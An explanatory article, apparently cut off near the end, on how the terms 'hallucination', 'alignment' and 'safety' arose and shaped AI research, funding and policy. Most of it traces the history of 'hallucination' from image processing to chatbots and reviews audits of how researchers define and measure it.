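# How the words "hallucination", "alignment" and "safety" shaped AI research and policy

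## How a technical word can influence research and policy

"Hallucination", "alignment" and "safety" are ordinary English words that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have adopted as technical terms. Hallucination usually means false or unsupported output from an AI system, such as a chatbot's citation of a book that does not exist. Alignment means making an AI system pursue intended or good goals. AI safety means preventing harm from AI. Researchers dispute which errors count as hallucinations, whose intentions an aligned system should follow, and whether safety covers every harm or only catastrophic ones. Some critics prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication" to "hallucination", and some governments now prefer "security" to "safety".

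People who raise these objections usually believe that the words influence research and policy. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that AI's vocabulary affects funding priorities, regulatory agendas and public trust. The paper uses "strategic polysemy" to mean keeping both a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday sense of a term in use, so that a speaker can benefit from the everyday sense and fall back on the technical one when challenged. The speaker need not intend this effect, as long as it is foreseeable. The paper supports its case with examples and philosophical analysis, but does not measure funding or regulation before and after a word caught on. A sceptic can reply that funding and laws respond to what AI systems do, and that vocabulary changes afterwards.

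### Language models, preference training and benchmarks

A language model is a program that computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 0.85 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney" (the figures are invented), and about one run in ten would then produce "Sydney" in the same fluent style. Developers train the model on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters to minimise the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The formula does not measure whether a statement is true. The same procedure produces both true and false statements, which is why LaCroix and colleagues object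 to using "hallucination", the name of a disorder of perception, for a system that does not perceive.

Preference training comes afterwards and adjusts the model towards outputs that people or other models rate higher. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit it so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is close to 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Because this training relies only on the ratings, if raters prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", the model becomes more confident whether or not its answers are correct. Researchers commonly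 count preference training as alignment work, but LaCroix and colleagues complain that such a narrow proxy falls well short of the moral harmony the word "alignment" suggests.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Concluding from a high score that a model can reason is an inference, and "construct validity", a term from psychological testing, means how well the evidence supports that inference.

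The terms used in benchmarks can easily mislead. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks, 8.1% of the total, often targeted notions such as "harmlessness" that have no settled meaning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the review as evidence that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. As a judgment about definitions, that seems too strong, because a reader who knows which contested definition the builders chose can still interpret the score. But when a benchmark gives no definition, the reader has only its name to go by.

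### What makes a word contested

A vague term becomes contested when the people who use it disagree about what it covers and something they care about, such as a score, a grant or a legal duty, depends on the answer. Suppose a model summarises a news article and adds the mayor's correct age, which the article omits. A researcher who measures faithfulness (agreement with the supplied text) would count the age as a hallucination, but one who measures factuality (agreement with facts about the world) would not. They would report different error rates even though they agree that the age is correct and that the article omits it.

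The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality whose meaning competent users never agree on, because people use them to judge a thing as well as describe it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person. When a research team announced in 2023 that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, people in the debate that followed largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether the term applied. "Alignment" and "safety" look like words of this kind, since almost nobody advocates misaligned or unsafe AI and every faction has a reason to want the label. "Hallucination" is closer to an ordinary ambiguous word, and an author can remove much of the ambiguity by saying which kind of error they mean.

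Disagreement about a word can be healthy. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite the argument that disputes over "privacy" let the concept adapt as technology changes. They worry about an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word gives the impression of a shared goal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds the same pattern in "alignment", a word that covers aims that can conflict and whose technical sound hides the moral disagreements among the people who use it.

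### Two warnings from within the field

AI researchers have complained about their own vocabulary for half a century. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) mocked, among other habits, his colleagues' use of the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic is a name that a programmer gives to a piece of code as a reminder of what it does. A computer runs a routine called UNDERSTAND exactly as it would under any other name, but McDermott warned that the programmer "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He proposed calling the routine G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

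Mitchell extended the complaint from programs to benchmarks, which researchers had named after the skills they hoped to measure, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When models outscored people on these benchmarks, news outlets announced in headlines that computers now read or understood language better than humans, although the benchmarks covered only narrow versions of those skills.

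Researchers are now having the same argument about "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to McDermott's G0034 test. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In that setting, the intermediate text was not working as a line of thought. Yet in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some earlier negative findings by Apple researchers as the product of a quirk in obsolete models. A program with a wishful name can therefore work extremely well, but McDermott's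 objection still applies when the name is used to explain why it works.

McDermott also expected people in other fields to have equally bad faults. If researchers in every science choose hopeful names, this habit alone cannot explain what is peculiar to AI, such as its cycles of boom and collapse.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, applied the complaint to machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They objected to "suggestive definitions", in which researchers coin a technical term with a suggestive everyday meaning and so introduce connotations they haven't argued for. Their examples included "curiosity" and "fear", which were names for training techniques. "Reading comprehension", once a grand challenge for AI, had come to mean accurate prediction on particular datasets. They cite an analysis of one dataset of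 questions about news passages, in which a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions and only 2% required several.

Their account also explains why such terms are hard to get rid of. Once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors must either adopt it and mislead some readers or replace it and confuse others. Lipton and Steinhardt did not want to remove all such terms, though, and allowed that a loaded term can reflect what inspired an idea and that strict standards can delay original ideas.

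Neither paper's argument requires that anyone meant to mislead. Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field, wrote that the "strategic vagueness" of its vocabulary was not a conscious deception. In the passages collected in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he writes that this vagueness makes methods seem more widely applicable than they are and makes it harder for designers to conceive of alternatives to the techniques they already have. The second effect, if real, would influence the content of research, but it would be very hard to observe because the evidence would consist of systems that nobody built.

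### Four routes from word to effect

A technical word has its most direct influence through benchmarks. Whoever builds a test for hallucination or harmlessness must decide which outputs count as failures, and developers who want a better score will work on those failures and neglect others. Mitchell calls benchmark performance the field's "preferred currency" in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A definition used in a popular benchmark can therefore have far more influence than one in a philosophy paper.

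Names also affect who joins a field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from a definition that many safety researchers would accept: the field includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy fits this definition, but the paper argues that members of the safety community often treat such research as marginal or as belonging elsewhere. Graduate students choosing a supervisor or a conference will encounter this narrower use of the term.

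Words also influence research through funding, because a grant call has to name what it will pay for. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the name was a practical alternative to "automata studies" and "complex information processing", and the proposal did not try to define intelligence. Such a loose name can bring many projects under one budget, but it can also keep people apart. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that without common terms, funders, researchers and policymakers risk working in silos and missing chances to collaborate.

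The last way a technical word can have influence is through rules. A statute or technical standard applies to whatever its terms cover, so its definitions can matter even when fashion and psychology play no part. Machine-learning papers had used "disparate impact", the name of a complex legal doctrine about discrimination, for a simple statistical equation. Lipton and Steinhardt think this left policymakers misinformed about how easily engineers could build fairness into their systems. They also suggest that anthropomorphic language in research papers was partly to blame when a European Parliament report considered rules for robots that "become or are made self-aware". That may be right, but the idea could just as easily have come from decades of science fiction.

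### Telling a cause from a label

The last example shows how easily a plausible route of influence can be mistaken for a demonstrated one. Investors took an interest in chatbot startups at the same time as papers and the press described dialogue systems in human terms, and Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledged that they could not determine which had caused which. Four questions help to distinguish a word that had an effect from one that came after a decision had been made.

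1. Did the word change before the activity did?
2. Did the content of the work change, or only its label?
3. Is there a comparison case, such as a similar field, funder or country that kept the old word?
4. Could a third cause explain both the new word and the new activity?

Timing rules out many claims about a word's influence. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a mathematical model of the neuron, and Alan Turing had written on machine intelligence, well before McCarthy's proposal. The name "artificial intelligence" cannot have started that work, though it may have shaped later research. Sometimes a field loses money and reputation first, and researchers change their wording in response. In 1984 McDermott imagined a collapse in AI funding after which, in words that Mitchell quotes, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." A collapse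 came about five years later, and Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" out of job applications.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a well-documented example of a misleading label. In the news article *nano a gigantic label* (2003), Eric Drexler, who had popularised the word, complained that scientists were applying it to work they had done for decades. The US Congress had just earmarked $2.4 billion for a national nanotechnology initiative. *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a blog post, asks whether nanoscientists would go back to being chemists and physicists if the funding stopped. *Hedging Your Bets*, by Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, found that firms' technical capabilities alone did not explain their use of the label. The number of papers or firms that use a word is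 therefore a poor measure of how much work of that kind exists.

Still, a label can change who gets funding without changing the science. *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) traces five communities in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005 and finds that futurists and government officials at first widened the field's boundaries to attract more money and cultural resources. A claim that a label changed funding needs different evidence from a claim that it changed which experiments laboratories ran.

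Comparison cases are valuable but scarce, because researchers around the world read the same papers and tend to adopt the same words within a few years. If two funders faced the same technology and only one renamed its programme, a later difference between their grants would be much better evidence that the name influenced funding than a rise in both funders' grants.

The hardest explanation to rule out is a third factor that caused both the change in wording and the change in research or policy. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people soon saw it make fluent false statements. Research on those errors would have grown under any name, so a rise in papers containing "hallucination" after that date cannot by itself show that the word attracted the researchers. A change of government poses the same problem for policy. New ministers can rename an institute and rewrite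 its tasks in the same week, in which case the new name is a result of their decision, not its cause. The name may still have later effects, for instance on who applies to work there, but evidence of them would have to come from the institute's hiring or output.

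## How "hallucination" came to mean a chatbot's false statement

Computer scientists were using the word "hallucination" about forty years before ChatGPT. In image processing, it meant adding plausible detail that the input did not show, which they wanted programs to do. Researchers in translation and summarisation later used it for output that departs from a source text. After chatbots appeared, people also applied it to answers to open questions, which have no source text.

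### Adding detail on purpose

In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (1986), Eric Mjolsness tried to design a network to remove noise from fingerprint images. Experts match prints by their minutiae, which are mostly points where a ridge branches or ends. Sweat pores and stray bridges between ridges create many false minutiae. In the basic design, each unit of the network has the value +1 or −1. To update a unit, the network adds up the units' values, each weighted by the strength of its connection to that unit. The new value is +1 if the sum exceeds the unit's threshold and −1 if it falls below. With suitable connections, repeated updating brings the network to a stable pattern.

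Mjolsness planned two stages. In the first, which he called "hallucination", he would find connections that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes. In the second, he would modify the network so that a real, noisy print would settle into a clean print close to it. He wanted the network to invent patterns only in the first stage, to give it the right "vocabulary" of outputs. The second stage worked on idealised one-dimensional slices of prints, but he did not achieve a satisfactory two-dimensional network.

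In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) used the word for the output of a program that worked. They wanted to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage. Their program could turn a face image of 12 by 16 pixels (192 in total) into one of 96 by 128 (12,288). They wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated".

1. Baker and Kanade took 596 photographs of 278 people and lined them up by hand, so that the eyes and the tip of the nose fell in the same places in every picture.
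2. They shrank each photograph by averaging blocks of pixels, which gave them a large and a small version of every face.
3. For each point in the large image it had to produce, the program compared the same place in the small input with the small training faces and picked the most similar one. It then copied the changes in brightness at that point from the large version of the same face.
4. The program computed the large image that best met two demands. It had to shrink back to the input, and its changes in brightness had to match the copied ones.

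The last step amounts to choosing the large image G that minimises

Σ(input pixel − average of the matching block in G)² / 2σ₁² + Σ(brightness change in G − copied change)² / 2σ₂²

where σ₁ is the expected size of the camera noise and σ₂ the expected error in the copied changes. Because the program made a separate choice for every point, an eyebrow and a lip could come from different people.

Baker and Kanade tested the program on 100 faces, enlarging them from 24 by 32 pixels. Measured against the original photographs, its average error was well below that of a standard method that fills in pixels smoothly. With about 5,000 training samples, including slightly shifted copies of the photographs, it almost never did worse than that method. It did worse on a set of mostly outdoor scenes, presumably because it added the edges of faces to things that were not faces.

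Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the procedure adds no new information. They still expected it to help people, because someone trying to say whether they had seen a person before would be "much more confident" with the larger image. They had not yet tested whether it improved face recognition. The added confidence appears here as an advantage, but confidence that exceeds the evidence is also the danger in a chatbot's invented citation.

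Researchers who enlarge images now also use the word for a fault. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts any content that could not plausibly be present in the small image, and counts departures from the true large image only to the extent that a viewer would find them anomalous. A wrong detail that looks natural can therefore score low, even though a plausible-sounding falsehood is the standard example of hallucination in a chatbot.

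A well-known early use of "hallucinate" for generated text also refers to deliberate invention. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next character of a text and then used it to generate new text. After training on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia, the network produced a passage in the style of an article, with a link to a nonexistent Yahoo address. Karpathy explained that "the model just hallucinated it". He captioned a page of fake mathematics from another network "More hallucinated algebraic geometry".

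Neither network was working from a document, and the address was false only when compared with the real web. Karpathy had set out to generate made-up material and was plainly delighted. His caption applies the word to the whole page, including its mistakes, so his usage is closer to Baker and Kanade's than to today's.

### Departing from a source

Three years later, Google researchers gave the word a narrow and entirely negative meaning. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". They found such translations easy to provoke and warned that these errors damage users' trust. The danger is greatest for readers who do not know the original language, because they cannot tell that a fluent sentence is unrelated to the source.

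*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) treated hallucinations as extreme faults of translation systems rather than ordinary mistranslations. It distinguished "detached" output, which is unrelated to the source, from "oscillatory" output, which repeats itself, and showed that particular kinds of noise in the training data could produce both.

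The word's use changed in the same way in image captioning research at about the same time. As Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Anna Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), among others, used "hallucination" for the error of mentioning an object that is not in the picture. For example, a program might add a bench to its caption for an empty lawn because parks usually have benches. This resembles what Baker and Kanade's program did with eyebrows, but a caption is supposed to report what the picture shows. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating hallucination as useful for generating images but usually unwelcome in describing them.

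The unfavourable sense had a forerunner in work on summarising news. Joshua Pearson's *Why "Hallucination"?* (2024) quotes John Tait's 1982 Cambridge thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, which criticised an earlier program called FRUMP. FRUMP interpreted a text by matching it to the expected contents of such texts. When it matched a text about something else to one of these expected stories, Tait called the problem "the hallucination of matches". He objected most to the lack of any warning. He thought it would be better for such a system to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text, which researchers now call abstention.

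The word suits these tasks fairly well. Ji and colleagues cite a medical definition of hallucination as something a waking person perceives "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus". In translation, the source sentence corresponds to the stimulus and the translation to the perception, so the analogy is at least reasonable for output that has no basis in the source. Such output is also hard to tell from an accurate translation, just as a hallucination is hard to tell from a real perception. A translation system perceives nothing, but a critic can compare its output with the source and identify what the source doesn't support.

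Research on summarisation extended the word to much smaller faults. Joshua Maynez and colleagues (2020) worked on programs that summarise an article in new words, and Ji and colleagues adopted two categories from that paper and related work:

- An **intrinsic** hallucination contradicts the source. If an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains one.
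- An **extrinsic** hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The example is a summary stating that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article does not mention China.

In translation, the word had meant output with almost no connection to the source, but in summarisation a single wrong year now counted as a hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination can also be true, like the mayor's correct age in the earlier example. Maynez and colleagues therefore separated faithfulness from factuality. Ji and colleagues kept that distinction and defined faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. They noted that a true addition can make a summary more informative, although most researchers treated such additions with caution because the source cannot confirm them.

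When researchers apply the definition strictly, it oddly includes some correct information. Language models sometimes reproduce private details from their training data, such as a real person's telephone number. Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination because the number does not appear in the source, even though the problem is that the number is correct.

### Questions without a source text

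By early 2022, researchers were using "hallucination" for tasks that differed in their inputs, in what counted as correct and in how acceptable invented content was. The table also includes the open questions that people ask chatbots.

| Use | Input | What the output should agree with | Did the researchers or users want invention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolsness, first stage | Random pattern | The general look of a clean fingerprint | Yes |
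| Baker and Kanade | Small image of a face | The small image and, in tests, the original photograph | Yes, if it was plausible |
| Karpathy | No source document | The style of the training text | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Sentence in another language | That sentence | No |
| Image captioning | Photograph | That photograph | No |
| Summarisation | Article | That article | Usually not |
| Open question to a chatbot | The question | Facts about the world | Not for factual questions |

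When someone asks a chatbot who designed a particular bridge, the question does not contain the answer, so any name the chatbot gives goes beyond the input. If researchers treated the question as the source, even the correct name would be an extrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues noticed this problem and wrote that research on generated answers had no standard definition of hallucination yet and mainly used world knowledge as the source.

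If the world counts as the source, a hallucination is a false statement rather than one that is unfaithful to a given text. Meta had already used the word this way in July 2021, when it warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, meaning confident statements that are not true. This change in meaning makes errors harder to identify. Anyone who reads both languages can check a translation against the original, but checking a chatbot's answer to an open question requires knowing the facts, which can change or be disputed.

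The looser meaning reached the public within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* quotes a *New York Times* article of 10 January 2023, which warned that a chatbot might say that Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk. The newspaper explained that AI researchers "call this generation of untruths 'hallucination'". This definition does not mention a source text, although the researchers who had popularised the term in translation and summarisation had defined it in relation to one.

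Grammarphobia points out that the new sense resembles an old one. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, "hallucinate" meant to be mistaken or, more rarely, to deceive. The medical sense of seeing or hearing things that are not there appeared in English around the mid-seventeenth century. The analogy with perception helps explain why the word suited translation, but the older meaning of being mistaken better fits a chatbot's wrong answer.

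In 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that no one in the field had "yet solved the hallucination problems", CBS News reported. In November, Cambridge English announced in *'Hallucinate' is Cambridge Dictionary's Word of the Year 2023* that the dictionary had added an AI-related definition of the word. The announcement described AI tools as having "hallucinated" information that was "false, biased or harmful". Harmful information can be accurate, so by then some people were using the word for almost anything a chatbot should not produce.

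### Conflicting claims of first use

Ji and colleagues write that "hallucination" first appeared in computer vision in Baker and Kanade's paper, and *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* gives the same origin. Both are wrong, because Mjolsness had already used the word in his thesis, submitted in September 1985. Some histories date Baker and Kanade's use to 1999 because *Hallucinating Faces* first came out as a technical report (Baker and Kanade, 1999). Pearson found no direct citation of Mjolsness in it, so Baker and Kanade may have arrived at the word independently.

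Ji and colleagues cite Maynez and colleagues for the term's use in text generation, but Agarwal and colleagues used it in a translation paper two years earlier. Ben Zimmer, a linguist who writes for the *Wall Street Journal*, pointed to the translation paper and to Karpathy's post. Both may have helped to spread the term, but Tait's complaint about FRUMP came more than thirty years before either.

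Other accounts trace the word back to the 1970s. CBS News, citing Dictionary.com, mentions a 1971 research paper on training computers to read handwriting. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* (2023) places the word's rise in 1970s models of biological neurons, but names no source. The handwriting paper may well be the earliest case, but its wording is unknown, so it is unclear whether the word described a fault or a technique. The earliest uses with a known wording are Tait's for text and Mjolsness's for images.

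*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) repeats a claim that researchers first observed hallucinations as distorted or fabricated elements in the output of image generators. The claim gets the word's early meaning wrong, though not its date. It applies the present meaning to earlier work, but in Mjolsness's work and in Baker and Kanade's, the word described what the program was supposed to do.

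### Pearson's argument about promotion

These dates bear on an accusation by the writer Naomi Klein, who argued that the "architects and boosters" of generative AI had settled on "hallucinate" as a word that lets them admit their machines are fallible while promoting the industry's favourite myths. Pearson, who teaches science fiction and cultural studies, found the argument so satisfying that he suspected confirmation bias. She assumes that because the word is useful to promoters, they must have chosen it for that purpose. Zimmer's account seemed to supply the evidence, since Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and the translation paper came from researchers working with Google.

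Pearson concludes that promoters took advantage of an existing word, and the history does not suggest that they coined it for the purpose. Tait, Mjolsness, and Baker and Kanade were not selling chatbots, and Karpathy's post appeared in May 2015, seven months before OpenAI was founded.

Pearson separately argues, drawing on the scientists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, that "hallucination" now makes false output look like an occasional lapse in a system that otherwise reports reality, although the same process produces both true and false output. Pichai's remark partly fits this argument, because it presents false output as a defect to be fixed, but he also said that all models have the problem. Pearson's evidence comes from reading texts. Showing that the word makes people trust chatbots more would require comparing readers who see false statements called "hallucinations" with readers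 who see them called "errors".

Pearson wants the public to adopt the meaning from image processing, in which everything the program generates is hallucinated, whether or not it is correct. He believes this meaning stayed separate from the one in text processing, although Karpathy's caption suggests that it carried over at least once. He also describes the image programs as indifferent to truth, which is too strong. Baker and Kanade's program penalised any face that did not match the input when shrunk, and they measured its errors against real photographs. A chatbot answering an open question has no such input to constrain its answer.

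## How many papers use the word "hallucination", and what they mean by it

In 2024, about a quarter of the papers at the main venues for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, contained the word "hallucination", up from one in fifty in 2019. Many authors didn't define the word, and the definitions that others gave differ enough to change which errors count as hallucinations.

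### Growth between 2019 and 2024

In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) searched for any form of "hallucination" or "confabulation" in all 12,418 papers that seven NLP conferences and two journals published over six years.

| Year | All papers | Word anywhere in the paper | In the abstract | In the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,841 | 36 (2.0%) | 5 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1,671 | 57 (3.4%) | 10 | 1 |
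| 2021 | 1,606 | 79 (4.9%) | 9 | 1 |
| 2022 | 1,706 | 136 (8.0%) | 20 | 7 |
| 2023 | 2,539 | 349 (13.7%) | 62 | 25 |
| 2024 | 3,055 | 748 (24.5%) | 155 | 47 |

Between 2019 and 2024, the number of papers using the word "hallucination" grew about 21-fold, but these venues also published two thirds more papers, so the share using it grew about 12-fold. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), which tracks words associated with chatbot prose, such as "delve", makes the same correction and criticizes earlier studies for reporting raw counts.

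The share of papers using the word "hallucination" quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, growing by about 60% a year. ChatGPT was released in late November 2022, too late to affect more than a few of that year's papers. After the release, the share grew by about 75% a year. Researchers were therefore taking up the word quickly before most of the public had come across it, although most of the papers that use it came later.

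Research on language models was growing at the same time. *LLLMs* (2025) sorted 250,000 papers from Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) venues and the preprint server arXiv. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of papers about language models rose more than fivefold at ACL venues and nearly eightfold on arXiv. *LLLMs* identified 14,648 papers about the limitations of large language models. Hallucination was the third most studied limitation, after reasoning and generalisation (coping with cases unlike the training data).

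The mix of limitations that researchers studied at ACL venues stayed fairly stable over those years, so hallucination research there seems to have grown mostly because research on language models grew. On arXiv, hallucination's share of research on limitations rose, as did the shares of security, alignment and a few other topics. If the name itself had drawn researchers away from other limitations, hallucination's share would probably have risen in both places.

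Researchers in some specialities adopted the word late. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) counted 5 papers on hallucinations in computer code in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 13 in the first half of 2025. Programmers already used the word "bug" for faults in code, so some of this growth could be existing kinds of work relabelled, as happened in nanotechnology.

### What a keyword search finds

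Counts depend heavily on the scope of the search. For 2024, the table above gives 748 papers that use the word somewhere and 47 that use it in the title. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta had the same difficulty in *AI Hallucinations* (2024), which searched fourteen databases for records from January 2013 to the start of October 2023. In Scopus, a general index of academic literature, a search for "AI hallucination" returned 1,445 records across all fields, 483 in titles, abstracts and introductions, and 49 in abstracts alone. In PubMed, a medical index, the query "AI+hallucination" returned 3 papers, and "Artificial Intelligence" AND "Hallucination" returned 103. Google Scholar returned 17,000 records, which they cut to 89 by requiring exact phrases.

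*An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the topic's growth with a chart of Scopus articles from 2013 to 2023. The search required "hallucination" and either "NLP" or "AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. It would also return a psychiatric study that used AI to analyse patients' hallucinations, and would miss a paper on false output that used the term "language model" but neither "NLP" nor "AI" in those fields.

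Maleki's team removed such cases by hand, including work on hearing voices and on "face hallucination", the image-enlarging technique that Baker and Kanade named. But new senses keep appearing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates how many references in scientific papers are to works that do not exist. In PubMed Central, a large archive of medical papers, the rate was between 0.11% and 0.24% for most journals. A keyword count groups this paper with research on how models fail, although it is as much about how scientists write.

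Some researchers use the word for falsehoods that they requested. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers spot false answers. They told ChatGPT that it was playing a game and had it falsify correct answers, for example by changing Napoleon's height from about five feet six to seven feet two. They called the results "minor" and "major" hallucinations. To defend this usage, they compared the definitions in eleven works. Six did not require the falsehood to come from a limitation of the model, three were compatible with their usage, and two conflicted with it. They also pointed out that well-known hallucination benchmarks contain planted falsehoods. Still, a false answer produced on request is more like Karpathy's fake algebra than like a chatbot's mistake.

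### Thirty-one frameworks

To find out what NLP researchers mean by "hallucination", Narayanan Venkit and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the field's online paper archive, up to 19 April 2024. They retrieved 164 papers and kept the 103 that dealt with hallucination in some depth. Of these, 38 were about chatbots and other conversational systems, 16 about summarisation, 14 about turning data into text and 12 about translation.

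Only 44 of the 103 papers defined the word. The auditors broke the definitions down into eight attributes. Three concern style (fluency, plausibility and confidence), and the others are intrinsic, extrinsic, non-factual, unfaithful and nonsensical. The auditors found 31 distinct frameworks using these attributes. Two frameworks can differ by a single attribute, so they aren't necessarily incompatible, but that attribute can determine whether an answer counts as a hallucination. Suppose a chatbot answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia but adds that it isn't sure. One definition that the auditors quote requires the error to be "exceedingly confident", which would exclude this answer, while a definition that covers every factual error would include it.

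Far more papers measured hallucination than defined it. The auditors counted 87 that did so, which means that at least 43 measured it without defining it. Their methods varied just as much:

- About 35% used statistical metrics, of which the auditors found 25. ROUGE, for instance, counts the words that a text shares with a reference text.
- About 26% used special datasets or trained models, 18 in all. One of them, CHAIR, checks whether the objects named in a caption are in the picture.
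- About 10% relied on human judges alone.
- About 28% combined human judges with statistical metrics.

A harmless paraphrase can lower a ROUGE score as easily as an invented fact can, so two papers that both report less hallucination may have reduced different things.

Maleki and colleagues looked beyond NLP, to medicine, law and other fields. Among 3,753 records, they found 333 that gave a definition or borrowed one. They found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release. Even within translation, one definition required the output to be "fluent but irrelevant" and another described it as "abnormal and unrelated". The team used ChatGPT to extract the main points of the definitions in each field, which is questionable because ChatGPT itself hallucinates, but they also printed all 333 definitions. The extracted points described hallucination as anything from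 a departure from established knowledge to plain nonsense.

For their audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed people who work with these systems. They recruited respondents through email, social media and 15 American universities, and received 171 usable responses, about three quarters from people in academia. About 92% considered hallucination a weakness of language models, and about 12% linked it to creativity. Respondents' own definitions of the word fell into 12 frameworks, mostly about whether output is true or faithful to the input. One academic defined hallucination as "When the model confidently states something that is not true."

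The survey's respondents were also asked whether another name would be better. About 54% preferred "hallucination" or had no alternative to offer, even though they did not agree on what the word meant. Of the rest, 40% named "fabrication". That is about 18% of all respondents, although the 40% figure is sometimes quoted as a share of all researchers.

### What human judges look for

Researchers often use human judgment as the standard for checking automatic metrics. From the papers that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation, Schmidtová and colleagues selected 61 in which people had judged hallucinations in text. These papers contained 64 separate evaluations, including 31 of summaries.

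Only five papers lacked a definition, a much better record than in the earlier audit, probably because anyone who hires judges has to tell them what to look for. The quality of the instructions varied. One paper told its judges to give a 0 for "no stuff that is not factual" and a 1 for non-factual content or gibberish. Another based its categories on newspaper practice, counting an error as major if a newspaper would have to print a correction.

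In most of the evaluations, judges compared the output with the source text. Only seven papers checked it against outside knowledge, and for 11 the auditors could not tell what the judges had used. By 2024 newspapers and dictionaries were using "hallucination" to mean false information, while most researchers who used human judges were still measuring faithfulness to the source. The large number of summarisation studies explains much of this difference.

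The auditors also found that researchers did not report how often the judges agreed with one another in 27 evaluations, which makes the results hard to compare. Of the 37 evaluations with reported agreement, only two had low agreement, which may mean that teams with poor agreement left it out. Among papers that used the word "hallucination", the share that also mentioned human evaluation fell from 64% in 2019 to 44% in 2024. The number that mentioned using a language model as the judge rose from one in 2023 to 40 in 2024.

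### Separating confident errors from admissions of doubt

A more recent audit, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 91 papers about text that had "hallucination" in the title and were published from 2021 to 2025 at five leading conferences on NLP and machine learning.

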